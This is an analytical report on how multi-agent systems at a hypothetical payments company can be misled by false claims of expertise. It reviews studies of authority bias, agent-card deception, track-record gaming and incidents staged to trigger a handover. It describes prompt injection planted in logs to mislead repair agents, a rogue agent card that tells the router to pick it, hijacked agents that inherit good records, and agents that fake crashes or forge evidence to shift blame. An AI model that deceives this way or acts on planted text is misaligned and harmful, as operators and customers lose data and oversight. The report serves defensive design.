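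A company can use this result only if it knows the agent's goals and how the agent misreads its information. It could study both before choosing an agent for a role, but it can't learn them from a message during an outage. The result also doesn't justify taking an overconfident agent's confidence numbers literally, since the employee in the example is always certain but wrong 20% of the time.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

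A scoring rule gives a forecaster points according to its stated probability and what then happens. One well-known example, the Brier rule, gives

1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it does not. If the agent believes the true chance is p, reporting c instead of p costs it (c − p)² points on average. The best report is therefore p itself, and rules with this property are called proper.

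Developers can use such a rule in training. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on simulated household tasks and scored its confidence at each step against the final outcome. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The model learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence had no effect on whether anyone gave it work.

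Scoring rules that normally guarantee honesty no longer do so when the forecaster cares about the decision as well as the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who is related to the owner of a banquet hall and benefits if the mayor holds a ceremony there. He proposes scoring rules that restore honesty by accounting for the expert's interest, but the designer needs some idea of how large that interest is.

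In the payments service, the database agent has to report confidence above 90.9% to get control. If it estimates its chance of being right at 90%, the penalty for exaggerating is less than 0.0001 points, so almost any benefit from control outweighs it. If it estimates the chance at 60%, the penalty is still only about 0.1 points.

A hostile agent that knows its repair is a pretext would lose about 0.83 points. If the outsider behind it expects to make $100,000 from stolen customer records, the loss would remove the incentive only if the outsider valued each point at $121,000 or more. The company cannot impose such a penalty, because the points belong to an agent that the outsider can abandon.

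The score may also depend on the company's decision, because if the company refuses the handover, nobody learns whether the agent's repair would have worked. The company should therefore score the agent's diagnosis, which it can often check afterwards no matter who did the repair.

### Reputation and the agent that needs to win once

Reputation seems to discourage false claims without special payments, because an agent that makes them loses influence in later incidents. It works reasonably well against sincere overconfidence, since an agent that isn't trying to hide its errors will reveal them over time, but people may be slow to learn from those errors. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI system whose accuracy differed between tasks. They revised their beliefs about its accuracy at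 roughly half the rate the evidence justified. They also carried trust over from one task to the next, so an agent might earn an engineer's trust on simple billing questions and benefit from it during a database failure.

A strategic agent can build a good record on purpose. Suppose the company initially considers every level of accuracy equally likely and then counts the agent's right and wrong diagnoses. After r right answers out of n, it estimates the probability that the next one will be right as (r + 1)/(n + 2). Ten right answers out of ten give 11/12, or 91.7%, which is enough for a handover. If the agent then makes a false claim, the company's estimate falls to 84.6% and the agent can't get control again, but the company has already lost $500,000.

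A longer record makes this worse. After 100 right answers and no wrong ones, the agent could cause nine bad handovers and still have an estimate just above the 90.9% threshold. The tenth would bring it below, but by then the company would have lost $5 million. An investigator would probably step in long before that if the sabotage were obvious, but a hostile agent can make its failures look like honest mistakes. In The Confidence Game, too, the agents that bluff on every hard task are those whose reputation can survive a failure.

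Whether reputation deters a strategic agent depends on what the agent expects to gain from future handovers. Suppose an agent loses all future handovers if it abuses one, and that after each handover there is a 90% chance of another. Staying honest is worth ten ordinary handovers on average, including the present one, so the agent gains from abuse only if it yields more than that. A company can make abuse less attractive by limiting what an agent can do with a single handover. But an outsider who has stolen the database agent's key and wants to copy the customer records once has no future handovers to protect, and the agent's good reputation makes the theft easier.

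## How AI agents respond to claims of expertise and rank

Whether the database agent gets control depends on the four agents that read its message. In experiments, language models sometimes accept a false account because of who gave it. They also sometimes make the opposite mistake of watering down a correct account, even though they know it comes from the best-informed member of the group. One of these experiments comes close to the message of 14:03, in which an agent vouches for itself, but none reproduces it exactly.

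### A false cause from a powerful colleague

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company whose payments system had been down for 47 minutes. A software release had caused the outage by cutting the available database connections from 200 to 20, but a reporter agent blamed an outside vendor. A reviewer agent had to decide what had gone wrong and publish an official finding.

Five records could show the reviewer that the reporter was wrong. The best evidence was that the company's own errors began about two minutes before the vendor's. But the reviewer had to choose to check the records, and it could make at most two reads. Opening a restricted record took 20 minutes, and the target for closing the incident was 30.

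The reporter gave the same false conclusion, word for word, in every run, and the researchers changed only who the reporter was. They tested ten models from 2025 and 2026 in four different reviewing jobs and ran every combination three times, which gave 120 runs per reporter and 480 in all.

| Reporter | Reviewers that opened a relevant record | Reviewers that publicly blamed the vendor |
|---|---|---|
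| Vice-president with power over the reviewer's staffing and ratings | 94 of 120 | 24 of 120 (20.0%) |
| Senior legal counsel | 111 of 120 | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
| Agent with no title | 116 of 120 | 5 of 120 (4.2%) |
| Engineering intern | 117 of 120 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

The vice-president's effect is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the lawyer and the intern could be. The lawyer's result is also weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a senior database specialist, because legal expertise doesn't help explain why a payments system fails.

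Status seems to have worked mainly by discouraging reviewers from checking. Of the 42 reviewers that opened no relevant record, 37 blamed the vendor, compared with only 2 of the 438 that opened one. Among those that didn't check, the reporter's rank made little difference: 23 of the 26 with the vice-president as reporter blamed the vendor, as did 8 of the 9 with the lawyer. These figures don't prove that requiring every reviewer to check would nearly eliminate the mistake, because the models chose whether to check, and a model that skips the records may also be worse at reading them.

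About 18% of the reviewers that opened a record still privately settled on a wrong cause, though almost none of them publicly accepted the reporter's explanation. The evidence helped reviewers recognize the false claim more than it helped them find the true fault. That is still useful to a company deciding on a handover, because it can refuse a bad claim without knowing the real fault.

Each reviewer recorded a private opinion after investigating, and only 3 of the 480 published a finding that contradicted that opinion. The reviewers were generally not hiding doubts to please the vice-president, so asking for their honest view would have exposed very few of the errors.

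A company that judged its agents by speed would have overlooked the problem too. Reviewers working under the vice-president closed the incident in 36 minutes on average, compared with 43 or 44 for the others, and missed fewer deadlines.

When the vice-president was the reporter, Grok 4.20 blamed the vendor in 8 of its 12 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 never did. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 both did better than the older models from the same companies. Newer models may therefore be less susceptible, but 12 runs per model are too few to be sure.

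### Title and power

The vice-president had both a high title and power over the reviewer. Ma and colleagues varied title and power independently in a smaller test of 48 runs, in which the reporter was either a vice-president or an engineer, with or without power over the reviewer.

| Reporter | Wrong finding with power | Wrong finding without power |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president | 50.0% | 25.0% |
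| Engineer | 58.3% | 33.3% |

Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points whichever title the reporter had, while the higher title did not raise it. Across matched runs, adding power changed a right finding to a wrong one seven times and a wrong finding to a right one once. If power had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

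The researchers picked two of the three models because they were easy to sway in the main test. The third, GPT-5.6 Terra, made no errors under any condition. With only 12 runs in each cell of the table, the test could easily have missed a modest effect of title.

Power in this experiment partly meant larger penalties for disagreeing. If the reporter had power, opening a restricted record added one point to the reviewer's "career risk", publishing a correction added two, and a formal dissent added four instead of one. A reviewer could have skipped the records to avoid the penalty, and then believed the reporter because it had no other evidence.

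### A check that ignores the reporter

Ma and colleagues then changed the procedure so that the agent writing the report could not enter an official cause until a separate checker approved it. The writer has to cite records it has read for this incident. The checker does not see the reporter's claim. It considers whether the order of events fits the proposed cause, how the cause would have produced the fault, whether reversing the change helped, and whether the evidence rules out other explanations. Each approval allows only one entry.

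In 20 new runs, no official report blamed the vendor, and the agents completed all 20 reports. Completion matters because an evidence check can also fail by being too strict, as an earlier version did when it blocked findings that the evidence supported.

It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the check. The researchers tested it on only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not report how often that model blames the vendor without it. The closely related GPT-5.6 Terra never blamed the vendor, even in the original test. Twenty runs without a failure are also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 16%.

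Still, the design addresses the weakness seen in the main test, because it requires looking at evidence before acting. The payments company could adopt the same rule for handovers, but the checker needs records it can trust, and much of the relevant evidence in the payments service comes from the database agent itself.

### When a label is enough

An agent can gain influence over other agents without having any power over them. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents handle a medical case one after another. The first added risk scores, and the second applied clinical guidelines and identified the right treatment. The third played a senior doctor with strong biases, who recommended a wrong treatment that looked safe. The fourth checked for allergies and dosing errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

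In ten runs, the last two agents had no information about the doctor's standing, and the final plan was right every time. In ten others, the researchers told these agents that the doctor was highly experienced but that authorities can be wrong. The final plan was wrong every time, even though the right one was already in the case file.

The clinical details were the same in both sets of runs, so the label caused the change. A single task cannot show how often labels have such an extreme effect. The design also included few safeguards against the error. The fourth agent had instructions to check procedure and not add its own clinical reasoning, so only the fifth was free to weigh the two recommendations.

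Rank and expertise are different reasons to believe someone, and a model may treat them differently. This could explain why this result differs from the finding that a vice-president's title made no difference. The title test compared a senior engineer with an ordinary one, and both could plausibly know about outages. In the medical test, the label described the doctor's experience with the specific task.

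The label also came from the people who set up the system, not from the doctor. The payments company has done something similar by telling its agents that whoever knows the most should decide. If the database agent persuades the others that it knows the most, the company's instruction requires them to defer to it. Reminding the agents that experts can be wrong may not help much, since the agents in the medical test had the same reminder.

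Agents can also strengthen a claim as they pass it on. In another of Ma and colleagues' tests, a finance manager leaned towards approving a discount but had no authority to grant it. Agents then turned the discussion into a series of summaries, records and emails. Of 146 first summaries, 137 left out the manager's hedging. When two later documents gave different statuses for the discount, the agent combining them chose the more definite version in 41 of 50 cases. In 38 of 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether anyone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

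A database agent might write that stalled transactions are a possible cause, and a billing agent might then read in a summary that the database agent has confirmed them as the cause. A company can avoid this by showing every agent the original message.

### The influence of an agent that holds its position

*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of authority. Two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better, over 12 turns in total. One played a member of the general public and the other had one of nine roles. Three roles rested on formal position (judge, foreman and management), three on personal respect (supervisor, leader and mentor), and three on special knowledge (specialist, expert and attorney). The researchers chose a task with no clear right answer so that the agents would not agree simply because one of them was correct.

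Roles based on knowledge or respect generally had more influence than those based on formal position. With GPT-4o and one set of 80 questions, the public agent's agreement with the "expert" role's opening choice rose from 70.0% before the discussion to 76.3% by the fourth turn, while its agreement with the "judge" fell from 86.3% to 85.0%. These differences are small. The expert's gain amounts to five questions, and the judge started with less room to gain. The study classed supervisors as respected people, and they were about as influential as experts, so it does not show that agents prefer specialists to bosses.

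For the payments service, the more useful finding from Choi and colleagues is that the influence arose because the agents in authoritative roles kept to their positions while the public agent was willing to move. The authoritative agent also had to take a side. When it rated the two texts equally, the public agent did not follow it.

An agent can therefore gain influence by giving a definite diagnosis and repeating it. A real expert may do this because it is right, and an overconfident agent because it does not notice its mistake. A hostile agent may do it deliberately to gain influence. The study used GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), so current models may respond differently.

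### When agents average an expert away

Agents also make the opposite mistake of not following a teammate who is right. Pappu and colleagues gave teams of four different models five sets of exam questions. They compared each team's score with the score it could have achieved by following a member with the right answer whenever there was one.

| Questions | Team not told who was strongest | Team told | Always following a member that was right |
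|---|---|---|---|
| Many academic subjects (MMLU Pro) | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Very hard exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

Teams that did not know which member was strongest fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of the best achievable score. The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives this range for teams that did know. The table implies that those teams fell 3.7% to 24.2% short, so they still wasted some of the expert's knowledge, but less than the conclusion suggests.

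The scores also show that agents respond to being told who the expert is. On the science and mathematics questions, teams scored 7 and 12 percentage points higher when they were given a single sentence naming one agent as the "relative expert on this topic". Each set had 100 questions, so part of the gain could be chance. If the effect is real, the same sentence about the wrong agent might well have lowered the scores, but the researchers did not test that.

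Teams made much less use of experts when they had to rank items. On the Moon task, the worst of three ranking tasks, the team's error was 82% larger than the named expert's. On the best, it was 59% larger. These experiments used two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The team was instructed to start from the expert's complete ranking and not to compromise, but the agents often compromised anyway. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater had little use because the spacesuits controlled their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

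When all four agents had the expert information, the team's error on the Moon task was 16.2, close to the 15.0 of an expert working alone, so discussion itself was not the problem. When only one of the four had it, the error was 25.4. Larger teams fell further behind their expert.

The experts may have contributed to the failure by giving way. On two of the three ranking tasks, the more often the expert changed its advice to suit the others, the further the team fell short of what the expert could do alone. This correlation doesn't prove that giving way caused the loss, but it fits Choi and colleagues' findings on agents that keep to their positions. Firmness can help a team use its expert, but it would also help a false expert influence the team.

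A majority can also outweigh the people with the evidence. Huang and colleagues set up a debate about an overheating smartphone. Engineers had diagnostic logs showing a software fault, while analysts had read customer reviews and wanted to slow down the processor. A moderator made the final choice. In one version, with seven analysts and three engineers, the moderator initially favoured the engineers' solution, which was correct, but chose the analysts' solution in all four runs.

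### Why resisting a saboteur is a different test

Compromise limits every team member's influence, whether or not that member is right. Suppose three agents rank an item ninth and the expert correctly ranks it third. The average is 7.5, so the expert has moved the team only a quarter of the way to the right answer. If the three correctly rank another item fifth and a saboteur ranks it fifteenth, the average is again 7.5, which is only a quarter of the way to the saboteur's choice.

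This may be why a saboteur did so little damage when Pappu and colleagues put one in a team. But they introduced it as an ordinary member, and it had no real expert to compete with. The test therefore shows how a team handles a bad opinion from an equal, and does not cover a false claim of expertise. It was also small, with three runs per condition and the same two older models.

A company can make its agents defer more, but this weakens the protection that compromise provides. Pappu and colleagues used a program to search for instructions that would improve teams' performance on the Moon task. The best instructions described copying the expert's ranking exactly as the safest strategy, and they reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. If a saboteur had taken the expert's place, the same instructions would presumably have led the team to copy the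 saboteur's ranking almost as faithfully.

### What makes the difference

Telling a team who its expert was did not reduce the error on the Moon task, but on three of the five sets of exam questions it closed more than half the gap to the best achievable score. The form of the decision probably explains part of this difference, because agents can average two rankings but not two medical treatments or two causes of an outage. The exam teams also used stronger models, which may have contributed.

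A full handover of authority has no middle option, but the company could create one by letting the database agent restart one component and change nothing else. The agents' habit of compromise would then be useful, because granting only part of the authority limits the damage if the claim is false.

Access to evidence also matters. In the test with the vice-president, most reviewers could check for themselves that the claim was false, and nearly all the reviewers that checked rejected it. In the medical test, the last agents had only the case file and two conflicting recommendations, and the doctor's label determined which one they followed. The four agents at 14:03 are closer to the situation in the medical test if only the database agent can read the database's records.

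The agents also have little time. Opening a restricted record took 20 minutes in the simulated company. If a check took that long in this incident, 1,500 extra payments would fail, compared with 1,125 if the agents waited for the engineer. An evidence check is therefore useful here only if the agents can finish it in a few minutes.

When the database agent sends its message, the only influence it lacks is power, because it cannot yet punish the security agent for disagreeing. After a handover it might be able to, for example by withdrawing the security agent's access or overruling its blocks. If power discourages checking, as the smaller test suggests, the other agents will be least likely to examine the diagnosis once the database agent is in charge. The company should therefore require the check before the handover and prevent the database agent from controlling the access of agents that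 might later contradict it.

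## Claims of skill made in advance: directories, routing and track records

An agent can claim expertise long before anything goes wrong. In many systems, a directory describes what each agent is good at, and a coordinating agent uses it to assign tasks. If the payments company worked this way, the database agent could get the incident at 14:00 without sending any message, because of a description its developer wrote months earlier.

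### The agent card

The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google announced in April 2025, includes a standard format for such entries. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the protocol is meant to let agents from different companies work together without access to each other's internal workings. An agent that needs help must therefore rely on what other agents' developers have declared.

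Each agent publishes an agent card, a short file at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must give the agent's name, description and version number, the addresses where others can reach it, the technical features it supports, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its skills. Each skill has a name, a description and a few tags. The database agent's card might list a skill called "transaction faults", described as finding and repairing stalled transactions.

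A routing agent reads other agents' lists of skills to choose which one to assign a task to, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. Google's software documentation defines a skill as something the agent is "highly likely to succeed at". But the required fields don't include a success rate or the name of anyone who has tested the skill, so the routing agent has to rely on the publisher's claim.

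### What a signature proves

An outsider might alter or replace an agent's card on its way to the reader. AG2's *Card Signing*, from the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, warns that this could send tasks to a different address, remove a login requirement or add skills the agent lacks.

A digital signature guards against such changes. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, the publisher's software first puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and then uses a secret key to compute a signature from it. The reader checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one word.

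A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key published exactly this card. The reader still needs to know whose key it is and whether to trust that publisher. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that operators need a rule for what happens when a publisher withdraws a key or a card. Signing a card and checking its signature are both optional.

The signature doesn't show that the agent has the skill. If the company's developers wrongly believe that the database agent can repair any payment fault, they can sign a card that says so, and the signature will be valid. It will also stay valid if an outsider takes over the agent, because the card has not changed.

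Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, tested both kinds of deception. They first asked models to find one genuine card among ten slightly altered copies. The models failed in about 82% of trials, not much better than the 91% failure rate of random guessing. Signatures would help here, provided the reader knows the genuine publisher's key. In the second test, an agent with a plausible card had functions that the card did not mention. The system never detected the mismatch, and its score on ordinary healthcare tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.60. A signature would not have helped, because the agent's publisher intended the card to be incomplete. Li and colleagues recommend making the listed capabilities verifiable and monitoring agents for behaviour that their cards do not mention.

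### Exaggerated cards attract tasks

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a test in which a security consultant gave a language model four agent cards and asked it to convert pounds to dollars. One card described a currency converter, and another described a rogue agent as good at everything. The model identified the converter as a direct match but chose the rogue agent. The rogue card also contained an instruction to choose that agent, so the test combined a false claim of skill with prompt injection. The consultant reports only one request.

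He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Description Deception Attack against Task Routing in Internet of Agents*, measured the effect of exaggeration alone. They added one agent with a false description to a directory of 527 real tools, then used five ranking programs to find the description that best matched each of 900 exam questions. When the description merely exaggerated the agent's abilities, the programs ranked it first for between 7% and 44% of the questions. When the researchers tuned the description to the subject, this rose to between 50% and 75%. A broad, generic description came first for at most 3%, so precision is not evidence of honesty, even though readers may find a precise description more convincing.

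A false description may rank lower in other directories. The real tools in this directory did jobs such as drawing charts, so the false description may have had little competition for questions about law or medicine. The experiment also measured only the rankings, and no agent carried out a task.

The payments company has only five agents, so it can write and sign all the cards itself and prevent agents from editing them. An outsider who takes over the database agent then can't exaggerate the agent's skills on its card, though the company's own developers still could.

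### A contract that went to the wrong reviewer

Routing can also fail when the chosen agent has not exaggerated its skill. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, a coordinating agent had to pick one of three agents to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. The candidates were a specialist in law, a specialist in commercial terms and a generalist, and each rated its own ability.

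Only the legal agent could read the company's policies, and a reviewer needed them to recognise the contract's most serious defect. The defect was an ordinary-looking clause that let subcontractors handle data in any country, while company policy allowed this only in the European Economic Area, with narrow exceptions.

The researchers ran the simulation 240 times across ten models. In 149 runs (62.1%), the contract went to a reviewer that didn't have the policies, usually the generalist. This happened in anywhere from 4 of 24 runs with GPT-5.6 Terra to 22 of 24 with Mistral Large 3. A review earned one point for finding the conflict with the policy and half a point for only flagging the clause as a concern. The legal agent averaged 0.84 points and the generalist 0.35.

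On average, the generalist's self-ratings matched its measured ability almost exactly, so it did not win by overrating itself. The commercial agent overrated itself the most, yet it received only 12 of the 240 contracts. Speed seems to have mattered more. The review was due in 12 hours, but the legal agent's instructions pushed it to estimate several days, and the researchers had told the coordinator that meeting deadlines was its main performance measure. The 62.1% figure therefore comes from a scenario that made the right reviewer look slow, and it is not an estimate of how often routing fails in real companies.

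Changes to the scenario support this explanation. The table gives the results for the standard version and four variations, with 30 runs of each.

| Version | Contracts sent to a reviewer without the policies |
|---|---|
| Standard | 23 of 30 |
| No incentive to take on more work | 19 of 30 |
| An extra round in which agents could revise their ratings | 18 of 30 |
| A written list of the agents' verified capabilities | 16 of 30 |
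| No time pressure on the coordinator | 6 of 30 |

Removing the time pressure also raised the average score for the serious clause from 0.38 to 0.72, so it produced the largest improvement on both measures. The list of verified capabilities helped much less, perhaps because the legal agent still looked too slow.

Before an outage, a company can decide which records an agent must be able to read to diagnose each kind of fault. The coordinator then doesn't have to weigh expertise against speed while payments are failing.

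Later stages caught most of the damage in the contract test. There were only 6 runs out of 240 in which the warning about the clause disappeared from the summary and the approving agent let the contract through. A handover in the payments service has no such later stage unless the company adds one.

Ma and colleagues also tested a fix that required a substantive legal review of each contract before the system could approve it. In 20 new runs with one model, the system approved none of the contracts and sent them all for further attention. However, every contract was defective, so a rule that blocked all contracts would have done just as well.

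### When confident agents keep winning

Ma and colleagues define a separate risk, called capability-signaling gaming, but did not test it. It occurs only when, over repeated rounds of selection, agents' self-ratings rise while their measured performance stays flat, and the agents with the highest self-ratings get a growing share of the work.

The closest evidence comes from the extra round of ratings in the contract test. The generalist described itself more assertively in 12 of 30 runs and less assertively in 7. One extra round is not enough to show whether such a change would continue or win the agent more work.

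In the payments service, the problem could develop if agents read logs of past incidents and learned that confident agents got control. The company could detect it by testing the agents regularly and comparing the results with their self-ratings. If the ratings rise but the test results don't, the ratings have become less informative.

### Track records by context

Instead of relying on descriptions, a company can look at how often each agent has succeeded, but a single overall success rate can be misleading. In *CADMAS-CTX*, Qiao (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on programming problems. GPT-4o solved 91% of the easy problems and Claude 90%, but Claude solved 57% of the hard ones and GPT-4o 38%.

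Qiao's system therefore keeps a separate record for each combination of agent, skill and context. The context describes how hard the task is, whether its parts depend on one another and whether it requires tools. Each record gets the score

estimated success rate − 0.5 × standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how uncertain the estimate is, and generally shrinks as results accumulate. The system passes a task to another agent only if that agent's score is at least 0.05 higher than the current agent's.

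If the payments company estimates success rates as before, with m = (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n attempts, the standard deviation of each estimate is √(m(1 − m)/(n + 3)).

| Record | Estimated success rate | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 3 attempts | 0.800 | 0.163 | 0.718 |
| 8 successes in 8 attempts | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.855 |
| 45 successes in 50 attempts | 0.885 | 0.044 | 0.863 |

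An agent with 3 successes in 3 attempts ranks below one with 45 in 50, although it has never failed. Its estimate is lower even before the penalty for uncertainty, because three results raise it only part of the way from the neutral starting point of 0.5. The agent with 8 successes in 8 attempts has the highest estimate, but the uncertainty penalty keeps it from having the highest score.

The highest score may still be too low for a handover. If the company applies its 90.9% threshold to the score, even 45 successes in 50 attempts are not enough. An agent that has never failed needs 15 successes to pass, or 10 if the company ignores uncertainty.

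Qiao tested the system on 300 real software problems, using two agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For problems whose parts depended on one another, keeping separate records for each context raised the share solved from 8.4% to 18.2%, and adding the penalty raised it to 24.8%. Simpler problems hardly benefited. A second test, on the GAIA set of general tasks, is hard to interpret because the paper's figures imply 31 correct answers to 25 questions of medium difficulty.

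### Starting from the agent's own word

Unlike the example above, Qiao's system starts each record from the agent's stated confidence, so a new agent's inflated confidence affects the calculation again.

Suppose an agent's stated confidence counts as much as two past results. An agent that states 95% confidence then scores 0.887 before it has done any work, while one that states the same confidence and has succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts scores only 0.881. An agent that claims to be certain gets a perfect score, because the formula then gives a standard deviation of zero.

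Qiao points out that real results soon outweigh a false starting claim. That is reassuring enough if the agent handles many small tasks, but one handover of the payments service could cost $500,000. Qiao also assumes that the agents cooperate and leaves strategic agents to future work. A company that expects false claims should start every record from a neutral estimate or from its own tests.

### New faults, easy tasks and stolen keys

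Records are least useful for the unusual faults that cause incidents. An agent with no results in the relevant context has a neutral estimate of 0.5 and a score of only 0.36. Dividing the records more finely makes such gaps more common. If the company's 310 past claims were spread evenly over five agents and the twelve contexts that Qiao's categories allow, each record would contain about five claims. Qiao's system can use a little evidence from a similar context, but someone has to judge whether the new fault is similar.

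The claimant should not make that judgement. In its message at 14:03, the database agent describes the fault as stalled transactions, which may be the kind it has handled best. If the company accepts this label, the agent has chosen which of its records counts. In the software test, the system solved 21.8% of the problems when labels were right only half the time, slightly fewer than the 22.3% it solved with no separation by context. Those errors were random, whereas a hostile agent would choose the label that helped it most.

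An agent can also build its record on easy tasks. Suppose the database agent has been right about 495 of 500 slow searches but only 2 of 4 failures that affected the whole service. Its combined success rate is 98.6%, but its score for those failures is 0.41. Separate records reveal the weakness only if the categories distinguish easy cases from hard ones. Within a category, an agent may still take the simple cases and leave the rest to others. The company also needs someone other than the agent to decide which diagnoses were right.

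Finally, an outsider who takes over an agent inherits its record. After 45 successes in 50 attempts, one more failure would lower the database agent's score only from 0.863 to 0.845. Qiao simulated an honest specialist whose success rate suddenly dropped from 90% to 20%, and the system sent only 4.2% of all tasks to the wrong agent. The system could adapt because it had 250 more tasks to learn from after the change, but the payments company may learn of a takeover only from the first bad handover.

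The company can reset an agent's record when it replaces the underlying model, but it won't know to do this if someone takes over the agent unnoticed. It can still use the record to decide which agent to ask first for a diagnosis, but before giving that agent control, it needs evidence from the current incident that doesn't depend on the agent's own claims.

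## Anomalies created in order to trigger a handover

Evidence from an incident is worth less if an attacker caused the incident, and the payments company gives attackers a reason to cause one. The database agent can normally change only database settings, whatever it tells the other agents, but during an anomaly it can get control of all of production by persuading them that it knows the most. An attacker who wants that control could cause an anomaly instead of waiting for one.

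Suppose an outsider controls the database agent and expects to make $100,000 from stolen customer records. If creating an anomaly costs $1,000 and leads to a handover half the time, each attempt earns $49,000 on average. An attempt would earn nothing if the company kept its normal rules during an anomaly. The average gain rises if the company makes its agents quicker to defer.

The attacker also has an advantage over honest agents. It can create the anomaly at an hour when the engineer is slow to respond, and prepare a diagnosis before anyone else notices a problem. If the fault is real, the attacker also understands it better than anyone else, having caused it.

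### Four ways to create an anomaly

The service normally has 5 failed payments a minute but had 80 during the incident at 14:00. An attacker could produce an alarm with or without a rise in that number.

| Kind of anomaly | Example | Failed payments a minute | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault caused on purpose | The database agent changes a setting so that transactions stall | 80 | A record of who changed what before the failures began |
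| False telemetry | Someone adds invented failures to the database log | 5 | A count of failed payments from another source |
| False reading of true telemetry | The daily backup slows some transactions, and the agent reports that they are about to block payments | 5 | A comparison with the same hour on earlier days |
| Exaggerated minor fault | One shop loses its connection, and the agent reports a failure of the whole service | 8 | A definition of a serious incident, fixed in advance |

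A brief disturbance can cause a lasting fault. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides 90 simulated failures for testing repair agents. In some of them, a short strain makes requests fail, the software retries every failed request, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the strain has ended. An investigator who arrives later finds a real outage whose original cause is gone.

False telemetry can come from the agent itself as well as from an attacker. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a banking agent based on GPT-4o that faked a system crash when a user threatened it, producing realistic error messages with memory addresses. The researchers first saw this in an uncontrolled test, so it does not show how common the behaviour is. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures by coding agents, lists 53 cases of forged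 evidence, including one in which an agent invented a history of changes to shift the blame for a crash.

Agents often misdiagnose faults without any intent to deceive. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested found the right cause in 38.1% to 72.6% of cases, depending on the agent and model. The researchers also added small disturbances that cleared up by themselves, and these affected the agents' results. When two faults occurred together, agents tended to explain only part of the problem.

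### Outsiders who trigger the alarm and supply its explanation

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with no special access could mislead repair agents through a system's public web pages. They used three simulated applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025).

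None of the applications had a fault. The researchers sent requests that were bound to fail, and the applications logged the errors along with some of the text in the requests. This text contained a plausible but wrong explanation of the errors and a matching harmful repair, such as going back to an old software version with a known security hole. More than 100 errors in a minute set off an alert, which started the repair agent.

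The agent chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of 180 trials. The attack succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1, which resisted more often than GPT-4o. It succeeded least often on the hotel service, at 82%, because outsiders could get text into that service's records only as part of a web address, which garbled the message. The attack also worked in 11 of 15 trials where the agent inspected the system on a schedule instead of responding to an alert.

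The researchers also tried ten cruder, well-known forms of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and none of them worked. In more than half of those trials, the agent recognised the text as malicious. The successful text looked like help with the agent's task, which may be why detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed it every time. A third detector caught it 15% of the time.

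The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned, and cited it as part of the cause. A colleague reading that report would find a true detail that an outsider was unlikely to know. The database agent could produce its 14:03 message in the same way, in good faith.

In this attack, the failed requests were real but harmless, and the log accurately recorded what the outsider had sent. A signature on the log would not have exposed the attack, because the application itself wrote those entries.

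### Newer models and working systems

Models vary widely in how often they follow commands planted in logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted harmful repair commands in realistic cloud logs and ran 160 trials with each of eight models. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86% of trials, GPT-4o in just over half, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 spotted the planted text in 72% of trials, but in 19% it issued a different dangerous command. It issued no dangerous commands when the logs were harmless, so the planted text probably influenced it. The same conclusion does not hold for Opus 4.6, which issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs (18%) as with planted text (16%).

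When Shah told the agents to report their findings without repairing anything, Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials, while the other models almost never did. This instruction would protect the payments company less than it seems to, because the database agent can do its damage through a report that persuades the other agents to give it control. Shah counted only commands, so the results don't measure this risk.

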